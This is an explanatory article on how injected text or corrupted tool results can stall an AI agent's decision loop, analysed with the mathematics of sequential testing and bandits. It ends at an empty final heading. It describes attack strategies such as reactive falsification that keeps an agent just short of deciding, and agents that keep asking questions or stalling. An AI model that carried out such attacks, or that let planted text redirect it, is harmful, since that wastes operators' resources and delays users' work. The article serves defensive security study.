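# How injected noise keeps AI agents from deciding, and how to bound their deliberation

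## How an agent decides that it knows enough

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task with tools that let it search the web, read files, query databases, send messages or run code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers once and then waits for its user, an agent takes many steps on its own and must decide after each one whether to continue or finish. It may act on too little evidence if it finishes too early, but if it continues too long, it spends money and time on evidence it doesn't need and its answer may come too late to be useful.

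An attacker who controls part of what an agent reads can exploit the agent's choice of when to stop gathering information and act. Most research on agent security concerns attackers who make an agent do the wrong thing, such as emailing out a password. In induced indecision, the attacker's input instead makes the agent gather information, ask questions or wait longer than the task warrants, and the agent need not do anything forbidden.

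### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

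Other agents differ in detail but share the pattern. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: the agent observes its surroundings through tools, reasons about what it has observed, chooses and carries out an action, and evaluates its progress towards the goal.

An agent in an accounts department might have to decide whether to pay an invoice or hold it. It reads the invoice, reasons that the bank details look unfamiliar, looks up the supplier, reads the result, and then judges whether it knows enough to decide. This is the completion judgement, the agent's own assessment of whether its task is finished. If the agent needs more information, it looks again, perhaps in the order records or on the supplier's website. In most designs, the model that reads the search results also makes the completion judgement.

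### How a run ends

Some harnesses query the agent's own model about whether the task is complete, and end or continue the run depending on the answer. Xu and colleagues give two well-known agent frameworks, AutoGPT and LangChain, as examples.

More often the signal is implicit, and the run ends when the model stops calling tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Running agents* describes a runner that loops until the model produces a final answer with no more tool work. Anthropic documents the same behaviour in its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models. In its example, an agent runs a test suite, finds three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, which now pass. The agent then writes a one-line summary, and the loop ends because the summary contains no tool call, without anyone asking the model whether it has finished. Unless the developer sets a limit, this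 loop runs until Claude finishes on its own. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found published agent code with no effective limit.

The remaining way to end a run is a check outside the model: a unit test, a comparison with a known answer, or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues consider this more robust, but note that it suits only tasks with objectively verifiable output. A test suite can verify a code repair, but it is much harder to write a script that checks an invoice, although a person in accounts can approve one. They judge that the vast majority of production systems rely on the model's self-evaluation or on the absence of tool calls.

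### Text that an attacker may have written

Prompt injection uses planted text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. *ATLAS* (2026), the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, distinguishes direct injection, which an attacker types in as a user, from indirect injection, which reaches the model through another channel such as a database or a website.

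Agents are mainly exposed to the indirect kind. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a typical case in which a user gives an agent a legitimate task and the agent consults an outside source to complete it. The attacker writes into that source and never has to contact the agent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what influenced an agent's actions, lists web pages, documents, emails, database entries, tool outputs and replies from third-party services as carriers. The invoice agent may encounter nearly all of these in one afternoon, and a fraudster who sends a false invoice also wrote the attachment and probably the supplier's website.

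The weakness comes from the way applications build prompts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that many applications combine the developer's instructions and other people's data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to keep the two separate. In Codex, according to Bolin, each item in the prompt does have a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. But nothing outside the model enforces that weighting.

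Khodayari and colleagues also measured how much injected text is already on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, added results from two services that scan internet-facing machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections by semi-manual review. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. The most common purpose was disruption or degradation, which accounted for 8,894 injections. Most of these were instructions to output garbage, and some were meant to produce enough text to exhaust the model's context. One template, found on 1,018 hosts, instructs the model to repeat the same string endlessly. Only 13 injections were meant to extract data.

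In 5,200 trials testing whether injected text works, 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markup.

Those rates are only partly reassuring, because the search relied on nearly 4,000 known phrases, most of them variants of an order to disregard earlier instructions, and so could find only blunt injections. It would have missed a passage that reads like an unfinished checklist and never mentions instructions. The trials also used a summary task, which has a natural end, and did not measure how long an agent kept searching. The obvious remedy, training agents on more injection attacks, is not dependable either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported research in which such training left agents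 easier to hijack.

Injected text can also distort the judgement that a task is complete. When a harness asks the model whether it has finished, the model answers from its context, which includes whatever the agent has retrieved. The model may therefore treat a planted passage that describes the inquiry as half done, or some further record as essential, as evidence that the task is unfinished. A reply without a tool call, the implicit signal that the agent has finished, is also vulnerable. The model generates each reply from the whole context, so text that makes another lookup seem worthwhile can delay that signal. Xu and colleagues call the deliberate use of this weakness termination poisoning.

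A second model can check whether an agent has finished, but the same false information may mislead both. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can set a completion condition with the goal command. After each turn, a separate, smaller model decides whether the condition holds, and if it does not, the agent goes back to work. This evaluator has a fresh view of the task, but it reads only the conversation and does not run commands or open files. If a false tool reply in the conversation misled the agent, it may mislead the evaluator too. The evaluator judges even a clause such as "stop after 20 turns" from the conversation. Claude Code also lets users attach a script at the same point in the loop, and the script can run a deterministic check on the files themselves.

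Whether a check counts as an outside one therefore depends on where its input comes from. If the attacker can edit that input, a script that reads a record is no better protected than a model that reads a page. Even a sound check shows only whether the work is done. If the condition can never be met, a loop that waits for it will run until something else stops it, which is presumably why Anthropic's evaluator can also report that the goal is impossible.

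### Gathering, asking and stalling

Induced indecision takes three forms. The simplest is endless gathering, in which the agent keeps searching, opening documents and calling tools after it has what it needs. Each call looks diligent, so a person reading the transcript may not find fault with any single step.

An agent that never stops asking questions is harder for the software to detect. Bolin notes that a turn can end with a follow-up question to the user, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) lists needing more context, along with completing the task, as a normal reason for Claude to stop. The harness therefore records such a run as properly finished. If the user answers and the agent asks another question, the log contains a series of short, successful runs while the invoice remains unpaid. Because each run is short, a limit on the steps per run would never trigger.

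A stalling agent does neither. It revises its plan, announces that it will wait, or reports that it cannot proceed. Claude Code guards against one version of this. When the agent answers the goal evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, the program stops the loop and returns control to the user, with the goal still unmet.

All of these are liveness failures, a term from distributed computing for failing to reach any decision, as opposed to reaching a wrong one. They differ from the hijacked actions that dominate the literature on prompt injection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists the usual harms as unauthorised tool use, leaks of private data, disregard of what the user wanted, and unintended changes to files or records. *IPI-proxy* (2026), which presents a tool for testing web-browsing agents, points to two categories in the 2026 list of agent risks from OWASP, a software-security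 foundation: Agent Goal Hijack, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation. If a hijacked invoice agent would pay a fraudster, defenders can forbid the payment, require approval for it, or trace the account number back to the page it came from. An agent in induced indecision only runs searches and asks questions that it is permitted to, so a rule against forbidden actions doesn't stop it.

Flooding a server also differs from induced indecision in who produces the traffic. In what MITRE calls denial of AI service, the attacker floods a system with requests to degrade it or shut it down. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes a similar attack, in which each request is ordinary and the attacker's aims include raising the victim's bill. In both cases the traffic comes from the attacker, and the operator can count it, throttle it or block its source. With induced indecision, the attacker may plant one passage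 and do nothing more. The victim's own agent then produces the traffic, under the victim's credentials, while working on a task that a legitimate user requested.

MITRE has catalogued part of this threat. On 30 March 2026, it added *Agentic Resource Consumption* to *Cost Harvesting*, its group of techniques that raise the cost of running a victim's AI services. The entry describes attackers who use prompt injection or poisoned tool data to push an agent into unnecessary queries, very broad searches or many distinct tool calls. It also covers self-delegation loops, in which the agent keeps giving itself tasks until the system stalls.

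MITRE rates the maturity of the technique as "Feasible", the lowest of its three grades. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines that grade as having worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades require success against a realistic system in a security exercise or use in a real incident. Prompt injection in general already holds the top grade, so attackers have a proven way to deliver the attack, but the evidence for this particular use of it still comes from laboratories. The entry is also narrower than induced indecision, because it counts the harm in computing costs. An agent that asks its user a fourth needless question adds almost nothing to those costs, but it still has not made the decision.

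### Stopping rules and the invoice

In the mathematics of sequential decisions, a stopping rule determines after each step whether an agent stops and acts or continues. The rule may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, but not on future observations. The stopping time is the number of steps the agent takes before stopping, and it varies from run to run because the observations vary.

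Many stopping rules use an evidence threshold, and the agent acts on an option once the evidence for it reaches that threshold. Others weigh the value of information against the resources needed to get it. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do by deciding after an observation than by deciding now, and the observation is worth making when this gain outweighs the resources it uses.

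A typical language-model agent has no such formula. Its stopping rule is implicit in the model's tendency to make another tool call, and two runs on the same evidence may stop at different points. The terms still apply because they describe what an agent does with its observations, not how it computes the answer.

Suppose the invoice is equally likely to be genuine or false. Paying a genuine invoice or holding a false one is worth $100, and a wrong decision is worth nothing. Each lookup costs $1 and indicates the correct answer 60% of the time, independently of the other lookups.

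An agent that decides at once is right half the time and earns $50 on average. If it does one lookup and follows the result, it is right 60% of the time and earns $60 on average, before paying for the lookup. The first lookup is worth $10 and costs $1, so the agent should buy it.

Suppose the first lookup pointed to "genuine". If a second lookup agrees, the agent still pays, and if it disagrees, the evidence is even again and the agent may as well still pay. One more lookup therefore can't improve the decision, so it has no value on its own. But making up to two more lookups and going with the majority raises the chance of being right from 60% to 64.8%, which is worth $4.80 and costs at most $2. An agent that considered only the next lookup would stop too soon here.

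The probability that an answer is right depends only on its lead, which is the number of lookups that support it minus the number that support the other answer. Each lookup multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so two opposite results cancel. A lead of one gives a probability of 60%, a lead of two 69%, a lead of three 77% and a lead of four about 84%.

An agent whose threshold is a lead of two can stop after two lookups if they agree, which happens with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If they disagree, they cancel, and the agent is back at even odds with the same choice it faced at the start, having spent $2. It stops after 3.8 lookups on average, and only about 2.5% of runs are still undecided after ten, though no fixed number of lookups guarantees a decision. These figures assume an honest source.

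## What corrupted observations do to an evidence threshold

An agent that decides at a lead of two settles the invoice quickly, but it has a 31% chance of error, too high for most payments. If the accounts department will accept only 5%, the agent needs a larger lead and more lookups. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how many more in the 1940s. He assumed that nobody had tampered with the observations, but the same calculation shows what an attacker must do to delay the decision.

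### Wald's test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses, here that the invoice is genuine and that it is false. After each observation, the tester divides the probability of seeing it if the invoice is genuine by the probability of seeing it if the invoice is false, and takes the logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the observation favours "genuine" and negative when it favours "false". The tester keeps a running total, accepts "genuine" if the total reaches an upper threshold or "false" if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise makes another observation.

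Each lookup on the invoice multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, so it adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, to the total if it points to "genuine" and subtracts 0.405 if it points the other way. The total is therefore 0.405 times the lead, and for this invoice Wald's test means waiting until the lead is large enough. An error rate of 5% means odds of 19 to 1, so the thresholds are plus and minus ln 19, or 2.94.

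The expected number of lookups follows from the average gain per lookup. An honest lookup moves the total 0.405 towards the truth with probability 0.6 and 0.405 away from it with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 0.081. This is the information per observation, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. Wald showed that the average total at stopping equals the average number of lookups times the average gain per lookup. The test ends at the correct threshold 95% of the time and at the wrong one 5% of the time, so the average total at stopping is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65. Dividing by 0.081 gives about 33 lookups.

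When errors are rare, the subtraction hardly matters, and the expected time is roughly the threshold divided by the information per observation. Raising the thresholds reduces the error rate exponentially but increases the expected time only proportionally, so each tenfold cut in the error rate takes about 28 more uncorrupted lookups.

Wald's formula assumes that the total lands exactly on a threshold, which would require a lead of 7.3, but leads are whole numbers. An agent that stops at a lead of seven needs 31 lookups on average and is wrong 5.5% of the time, just over the 5% limit. It therefore has to wait for a lead of eight, which takes an average of 37 lookups and lowers the error rate to 3.8%.

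### Pure noise still produces a decision

Suppose an attacker corrupts the source so that each lookup is equally likely to point either way. The evidence then no longer drifts towards the truth, and one might expect the agent to search forever.

An agent whose lookups are equally likely to raise or lower its lead by one still reaches a decision, because its lead follows a random walk. From a lead of x, the next lookup takes the lead to x + 1 or x − 1, and the squares of those average x² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per lookup on average. The agent stops when its lead reaches 8 in either direction, where the squared lead is 64, so the average run lasts 64 lookups. Fewer than 3% of runs are still undecided after 200.

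When the source is pure noise, the agent's decision is no better than a coin flip, although the agent calculates its risk of error at under 4%. The noise less than doubles the length of the search. With a fixed evidence threshold, pure noise therefore mainly causes the agent to decide wrongly rather than preventing it from deciding.

### Steady lies and push-back

Now suppose the attacker replaces lookups at random, with a corruption rate of 10%. If every replacement points to the wrong answer, a lookup is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. An agent unaware of the attack still waits for a lead of eight. It stops after about 57 lookups on average and is wrong about 22% of the time.

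The error rate rises because the agent overestimates how informative each lookup is. It treats each result as multiplying the odds by 1.5, when the true factor is 0.54/0.46, or 1.17. At a lead of eight, it therefore estimates the odds at 26 to 1 when they are 3.6 to 1.

*Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) analyses Wald's test when the tester has the wrong probabilities. For high thresholds, the expected time is the threshold divided by the score's actual average gain. Here that gain has fallen from 0.081 to 0.032. The paper also proves that if the gain becomes negative, the probability of error tends to one as the thresholds rise. That happens to the invoice at a corruption rate of 30%, where only 42% of lookups are correct. The agent then stops after 43 lookups and is wrong 93% of the time, and a higher threshold would make it wrong more often.

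A steady liar thus causes a wrong decision, and at 30% does so almost as fast as an honest source would lead to a right one. An attacker who wants delay needs a different strategy for the same false results. A reactive attacker sees the earlier observations, so it can always use the next false one to back the answer that is behind. The table compares the two strategies for an agent that waits for a lead of eight. When the lead is zero, the reactive attacker backs the wrong answer.

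| What the agent reads | Average lookups | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest results | 37 | 3.8% |
| Coin flips | 64 | 50% |
| 10% false, always for the wrong answer | 57 | 22% |
| 10% false, always against the answer in the lead | 60 | 3.2% |
| 30% false, always for the wrong answer | 43 | 93% |
| 30% false, always against the answer in the lead | 316 | 3.5% |

When 10% of observations are corrupted, the attacker gains very little by pushing the evidence back from the threshold. At 30%, doing so makes the search more than eight times as long as an honest one. The agent still usually reaches the right answer, so an auditor who checked only its decisions would miss the attack.

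At the higher rate, the lead tends to return to zero whichever answer is ahead. The next lookup extends the lead with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, when the correct answer is ahead, and 28% when the wrong answer is. The agent therefore needs an unlikely run of agreeing results to reach a lead of eight. Raising the threshold to nine would increase the average from 316 lookups to 467.

These runs still end, because the attacker gets a random share of the lookups and sometimes misses the ones that matter. An attacker who can choose which lookups to replace can supply a contrary result every time the lead reaches seven, so that it never reaches eight. Five honest lookups raise the lead by one on average, and one replacement lowers it by one, so the attacker needs to replace only about one lookup in six to keep the agent searching forever. With a smaller share, the lead grows in the long run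 and the agent eventually decides.

This attack requires a source that can answer each query based on the previous ones. A server that the agent queries repeatedly could do that, but a passage planted once on a web page could not.

### Rules that raise their own demands

An attacker doesn't need to react if the stopping rule becomes harder to satisfy as observations come in. Suppose the agent stops only when its result is statistically significant by the common test of two standard errors. For the invoice, that means a lead of at least twice the square root of the number of lookups, such as ten after 25 lookups or 20 after 100. Uncorrupted evidence satisfies this rule fairly easily, because the average lead grows by 0.2 per lookup and reaches the required 20 by the hundredth.

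On pure noise, the expected time is infinite. If it were finite, the average squared lead at stopping would equal the average number of lookups, by the same argument that gave 64 above. But this rule stops only when the squared lead is at least four times the number of lookups, so the two averages can't be equal. Every run stops eventually, and one in eight stops after only four lookups, when all four agree, but some last so long that the average is infinite.

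A rule based on estimated variance is weaker still, because a single false value can keep the agent collecting data for longer. Suppose the agent estimates the usual size of a supplier's invoices by reading old records until the standard error of its average is below $10. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of records. If honest amounts have a standard deviation of $100, the agent needs about 100 records.

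Suppose the attacker inserts one record that is $10,000 too high. Among n records, this error adds about 10,000²/n to the estimated variance, so the squared standard error becomes roughly 100²/n + 10,000²/n². It doesn't fall to 10² until the agent has read about 1,050 records, so one false record in about a thousand makes the search ten times as long. If the record were $100,000 too high, the agent would have to read about 10,000. An attacker who inserts a larger error each time the agent is nearly finished can delay it indefinitely, even as the fraction of false records shrinks towards zero.

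The lead rule does not have this weakness. Replacing one correct lookup with a false one changes the lead by two, and the agent needs about ten uncorrupted lookups to recover.

*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) points out that no method can estimate a mean or a variance when some of the observations may take any value. Even when values are limited, as in the paper's example of a salary survey with answers between zero and a million dollars, corrupting a tenth of the answers can move the mean by about $100,000. The median moves much less, because a false answer counts as one answer however extreme it is. A rule that caps the weight of each observation gives the same protection.

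### When an attacker cannot prevent a decision

A reactive attacker can thus greatly delay some tests. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) established when a well-designed test will still finish. In its model, each hypothesis comes with a set of probability distributions. Before each observation, the attacker picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set, knowing everything the tester has seen so far.

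At a corruption rate of 10%, if the invoice is genuine, the attacker can set the probability that a lookup points to "genuine" anywhere from 54%, by always lying, to 64%, by always supporting the truth. The range is 36% to 46% if the invoice is false. The closest pair, meaning the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart, is therefore 54% and 46%.

The theorem requires that the two sets do not overlap, that each is closed and convex so the attacker can mix strategies, and that every outcome is possible under every distribution. A test then exists whose expected time is finite whatever the attacker does. As the permitted error rate shrinks, the expected time approaches the logarithm of one over that rate, divided by the divergence between the closest pair of distributions from the two sets.

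The test is Wald's, with the closest pair in place of the honest probabilities. Its proof uses a property of the divergence similar to Pythagoras's theorem. Whichever distribution in the set the attacker uses, the score moves towards the truth, on average, at least as fast as it does under the distribution in the closest pair. In the invoice example, the lead grows by an average of 0.08 per lookup if the attacker always lies, and faster under any other strategy.

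This minimum holds at every step, whatever has happened before, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting for a better moment. The score minus the guaranteed growth is therefore a submartingale, a process that never falls on average, so the expected time to stop is at most the score at stopping divided by the guaranteed growth per observation. This bound is finite because the score can overshoot the threshold by at most one observation's worth. Modak and colleagues also show that the probability of a much longer run falls exponentially with its length.

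The test must be reliable as well as quick. Under the wrong hypothesis, the likelihood ratio built from the closest pair averages at most 1, whatever the attacker does. The probability that it reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, and the same reasoning gives a threshold for any other error rate. Because divergence depends on which distribution comes first, the full test keeps two scores, one for each direction. In the invoice example, the two are the same.

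No test can improve on this speed in the limit of small errors. An attacker can prevent any improvement by using the closest pair at every step, regardless of what the tester has seen. In that limit, an attacker who reacts to the tester's observations can therefore cause no more delay than one who corrupts them the same way at every step.

In the invoice example, the difference is small even at ordinary error rates. At a corruption rate of 10%, a lead of 19 keeps the error rate under 5%. Against a steady liar, the agent takes 216 lookups on average to reach that lead. Against any attacker in the model, the average is at most 19/0.08, or about 238.

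The model limits the attacker's share of each lookup separately, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who saves up replacements and uses them all at a lead of 18. The earlier balance of one lookup in six still applies to the overall share.

### What reliability costs on the invoice

An agent that knows the corruption rate can design its test for the worst case. The table gives Wald's approximation for an error rate of 5%.

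| Corruption rate | Correct lookups, at worst | Lead needed | Expected lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 7.3 | 33 |
| 10% | 54% | 18.4 | 207 |
| 15% | 51% | 73.6 | about 3,300 |
| One sixth or more | 50% or fewer | none is enough | no reliable test |

The number of lookups needed rises slowly at first, then very steeply as the corruption rate nears one sixth. Close to that limit, it grows with the inverse square of the remaining distance, so a corruption rate of 16% would require more than 20,000 lookups. At $1 each, even the 207 lookups needed at 10% cost more than the $100 that a correct decision is worth.

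The agent that ignored corruption needed 57 lookups at 10%, but was wrong 22% of the time. The two agents count the same thing and differ only in the lead they wait for. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas observe that this is true of Wald's test generally. Using the wrong probabilities changes the speed of the random walk, and suitable thresholds can compensate. But choosing those thresholds requires knowing the true probabilities, and an agent rarely knows what share of its search results an attacker wrote.

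A small error in estimating the corruption rate can waste data or make a test useless. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied tests that fix the number of observations in advance. They found pairs of hypotheses, with only three possible outcomes, for which a proportionally tiny rise in the corruption rate greatly increases the number of observations needed. A tester who slightly overestimates the rate may therefore collect far more data than necessary. Underestimating is worse because, for some pairs, a test designed for a rate just below the true one fails completely as the data accumulate, and its two error probabilities add up to one.

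Vallinayagam and colleagues show that corruption leaves the required number of observations essentially unchanged if its rate is small enough relative to the difference between the hypotheses. They also found that an attacker who sees the whole dataset before corrupting it gains almost nothing over one who must commit in advance, which agrees with the sequential result.

### Where the evidence runs out

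At a corruption rate of one sixth, an attacker who falsifies every corrupted lookup reduces correct lookups to exactly 50%. The results are then distributed like fair coin flips whether the invoice is genuine or false. Above one sixth, the attacker can produce the same distribution by falsifying slightly fewer of the corrupted lookups. In the theorem's terms, the two sets of distributions overlap, and the attacker can choose a distribution that belongs to both.

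Once noise makes each sequence of observations as probable when the invoice is false as when it is genuine, no test can tell the two cases apart. Any decision rule will accept "genuine" equally often in both. If the rule always reaches a decision, its two error probabilities add up to one, as they would for a coin flip. More lookups don't help, because the results still have the same probabilities in both cases. An agent that requires real certainty will therefore keep searching indefinitely, and to stop it has to accept that it may be guessing.

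The limit rises with the accuracy of honest lookups. If an honest lookup is correct with probability q, the limit is 1 − 1/(2q), which is about 9% when lookups are right 55% of the time and 44% when they are right 90% of the time.

The corruption rate needed to reach the limit also depends on what the attacker can see. The calculation above assumes that the attacker replaces lookups blindly and wastes some replacements on results that already pointed the wrong way. An attacker who sees each true result first, and changes only the correct ones, reaches the limit by corrupting one tenth of lookups instead of one sixth. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that, in general, this advantage is worth no more to the attacker than doubling the corruption rate, up to a constant factor in the number of observations.

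An agent can do better if it knows which source each result came from and the attacker controls only some of the sources. *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (Li, Mo and Hao, 2019) considers s sensors that all report at every step. An attacker controls a fixed set of c sensors, and the tester knows c but not which sensors are in the set. The best possible speed of the test, measured as log(1/error rate) per unit of time, is proportional to s − 2c.

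Each source an attacker captures makes two sources uninformative. Suppose an invoice agent has ten sources and the attacker can capture three. If the invoice is genuine, the attacker captures the first three and makes them behave as they would for a false one. If it is false, the attacker captures the last three and makes them behave as they would for a genuine one. The first three point to "false" in both cases, and the last three point to "genuine" in both. Only the middle four carry any information, so the decision takes two and a half times as long as with ten honest sources. If the attacker could capture five, none of the ten would carry any information.

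Li and colleagues matched this limit with a voting rule that keeps a separate total for each source and decides once s − c of the totals (seven in this example) have crossed the same threshold. If the tester knows only an upper bound on the number of captured sources, the rule still works, but the guaranteed speed falls to s minus that bound minus the true number.

The tolerable share is now almost half, compared with one sixth when false results could appear anywhere. The tester can become nearly certain what each source supports by tracking it over time, and can then accept what the majority supports because most sources are honest. This higher tolerance requires a fresh, independent result from every source at every step, which an agent doesn't get by rereading the same web page.

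### Choosing the best of several options

Agents often have to choose among more than two options, as when picking the most reliable of five suppliers. Statisticians call this best-arm identification, after a gambler who tries the arms of several slot machines to find the one that pays best. Corruption imposes a similar limit on this kind of choice.

Altschuler and colleagues studied a tester who samples the options one at a time and stops when confident which is best. Each sample has a fixed probability of being corrupted, and a corrupted sample can take any value. They define the best option as the one with the highest median. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) uses the more usual definition, the highest mean, for uncorrupted rewards that are rarely far from their average.

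False samples can add an error to each median that more data cannot remove. At a corruption rate of 10%, an attacker can move the apparent median up to about the 56th percentile of the honest values or down to about the 44th. Altschuler and colleagues therefore replace the gap between two options with an effective gap, which is the true gap minus the possible error in both medians. The number of samples needed to separate the options grows roughly with the inverse square of the effective gap. If the best supplier leads by ten points and each median can be off by four, the effective gap is two, and the comparison takes about 25 times as many samples as it would without corruption. If each median can be off by five, the effective gap is zero, and the two suppliers may look identical no matter how many samples are collected.

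One of their methods samples every remaining option in turn, drops those that have clearly fallen behind, and repeats until one is left. It is guaranteed to finish with the right answer only if the effective gap is positive. Otherwise, an attacker can keep the two leaders level so that neither is dropped, and the loop can run indefinitely. The method can stop early if the tester will accept an option that is nearly the best.

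Other agents have a fixed number of samples and must choose when they run out, so corruption leads to wrong choices instead of delay. *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) studies this setting with rewards between zero and one and an attacker who can alter them by a limited total amount. It proves that if the average alteration per step exceeds twice the gap between the best option and the runner-up, every method has cases in which it fails about half the time or more, however many samples it takes.

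The attack reverses the order of the two leaders. If one supplier delivers on time 80% of the time and the next 75%, the attacker turns enough of the first supplier's successes into failures to make its rate look like 70%. The second supplier then appears to lead by the same five points. With a larger allowance, the attacker can turn every success into a failure, so that all the suppliers look the same and the agent can only pick one at random. Again, the attacker can plan this before the agent takes its first sample.

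At lower levels of corruption, a method that randomises its choices can still succeed. Zhong and colleagues divide the samples into phases, pick at random which surviving option to sample at each step, and discard the weaker options after each phase. In the single-phase version, the probability of missing the best option falls exponentially with the number of samples, as long as the average alteration is below one eighth of the gap. Their results don't settle what is possible when the average alteration is between one eighth of the gap and twice the gap.

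Randomness helps because the attacker must decide which rewards to alter before knowing which option the agent will sample. Successive halving, a well-known method, follows a fixed schedule, so the attacker can predict which rewards the agent will see and alter only those. This reduces the amount of corruption the method can withstand by a factor of roughly the number of options. When corruption is too high for the randomised method to find the best option, its choice gets worse gradually, and the guaranteed limit on how far that choice falls short of the best option rises in proportion to the average alteration.

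## How long a source of information can delay a rational agent

An agent that searches until one option leads by a fixed amount ignores the resources the search uses, so an attacker who can choose which lookups to falsify can keep it just short of its threshold forever. An agent that weighs the value of further lookups against the resources they use is harder to delay. Suppose an attacker controls the only source such an agent can consult and wants the agent to consult it as many times as possible. The attacker can report anything at each step, but the agent knows the attacker's strategy and draws the right conclusions from each report.

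Economists study how long a source of information can delay a rational agent because the problem also arises for websites funded by advertising. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) work out every pattern of delay that such a source can produce.

### The value-over-cost bound

The agent will not pay more for information than it expects to gain from it. In the invoice example, an agent at even odds earns $50 on average by deciding at once and would earn $100 if it knew the truth, so full information is worth $50. If the agent is already 70% sure that the invoice is genuine, it earns $70 on average by deciding at once, so full information is worth only $30.

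Write φ for the value of full information at the agent's current belief, c for the cost of a lookup, and T for the number of lookups the agent will still make. The agent can't end up better informed than knowing the truth, so continuing earns at most 100 − c·E[T] on average. Deciding now earns 100 − φ. A rational agent continues only if the first figure is at least as large as the second, which means that

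E[T] ≤ φ/c.

With lookups at $1, the expected wait is at most 50 lookups at even odds and 30 at a belief of 0.7.

The same argument applies after every lookup, using the agent's beliefs at that point. An agent that has already made 200 lookups on the invoice still expects to make at most 50 more, because full information is never worth more than $50. Very long runs are therefore rare. With at most 50 lookups expected, at most half of runs reach 100, and at most half of those continue for another 100, so at most one run in 32 reaches 500.

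The bound is a ratio, so it is large when each lookup costs little. If a lookup costs one cent, the bound for the same invoice is an expected 5,000 lookups, and if the agent treats tool calls as free, the bound is infinite. The cost must also include the harm done by delay, such as a late-payment fee, or the agent will wait longer than it should.

An honest source delays the agent far less than the limit. When each lookup is right 60% of the time, the agent's best strategy is to wait until one answer leads by four. This takes 13.4 lookups on average and leaves the agent with about $70 after costs. An attacker can delay the same agent almost four times as long.

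### How a source reaches the bound

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an attacker can produce any achievable pattern of delay with a simple source. At each step, the source either reveals the whole truth or gives no answer, and as long as it gives none, the agent's uncertainty never decreases.

The proof takes any source and alters it without changing when the agent stops. With the honest source, for example, the agent waits for a lead of four. The attacker can alter this source to reveal the truth whenever the lead would have reached four. The agent still stops at that point, but it is now right every time instead of 84% of the time, so it has more reason to wait.

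The attacker can also hide the intermediate results and report only that there is no answer yet. Under the honest source, the agent sometimes had a lead of three, which made it 77% sure and gave it some reason to stop. Now it can't distinguish a lead of three from a lead of zero, so its belief stays at 50%, where the expected reward for deciding immediately is lowest. In general, an agent that knows less can't expect to do better by acting immediately.

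After both changes the agent still makes 13.4 lookups on average, but it expects to finish with $86.60 after costs, compared with $50 for deciding at once. The attacker can use up that $36.60 difference by adding 36.6 lookups to the average wait, bringing it to 50. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a source that does as well as possible for itself always takes the entire gain, leaving the agent no better off on average than if it had never looked.

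An attacker can cause an average delay of 50 lookups in different ways. It can reveal nothing until the 50th lookup and then reveal the truth, which gives the most predictable delay. This suits an attacker that gains less from each extra step than from the one before. Alternatively, the attacker can reveal the truth with a probability of 1 in 50 at every lookup, which gives the most variable delay, with about 5% of runs lasting longer than 150 lookups. This suits an attacker that gains most from a few extremely long runs.

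Suppose the attacker gains only if the agent is still undecided at a deadline, its 100th lookup. The attacker's best plan is to combine random answers with silence. It answers with a probability of 1 in 50 at each of the first 50 lookups, then stays silent for 50 more before revealing the truth. This succeeds about 36% of the time. The attacker would always succeed if the deadline were the 50th lookup, and would succeed about 5% of the time if it were the 200th.

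When the agent starts out fairly sure, the attacker may first have to make it less sure. With the agent that is 70% confident that the invoice is genuine, the attacker answers the first lookup with "genuine" with probability 41%, "false" with probability 1%, and otherwise gives no answer. If the agent receives no answer, its belief falls to exactly 50%, because a genuine invoice would probably have been confirmed by now. It will then accept an average of 50 further lookups, up from 30 at the outset. The overall average is still 30, because 42% of runs end at the first lookup.

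A fraudster may also care which action the agent chooses. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider an agent choosing between two actions and a source that benefits separately from delay and from one of the actions. They show that the source should either delay the agent as long as possible and then tell the truth, or stay silent until a fixed time and then make a single slanted report. A slanted report is worth less to the agent than the truth, so the agent won't wait as long for it.

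### Sunk costs and broken promises

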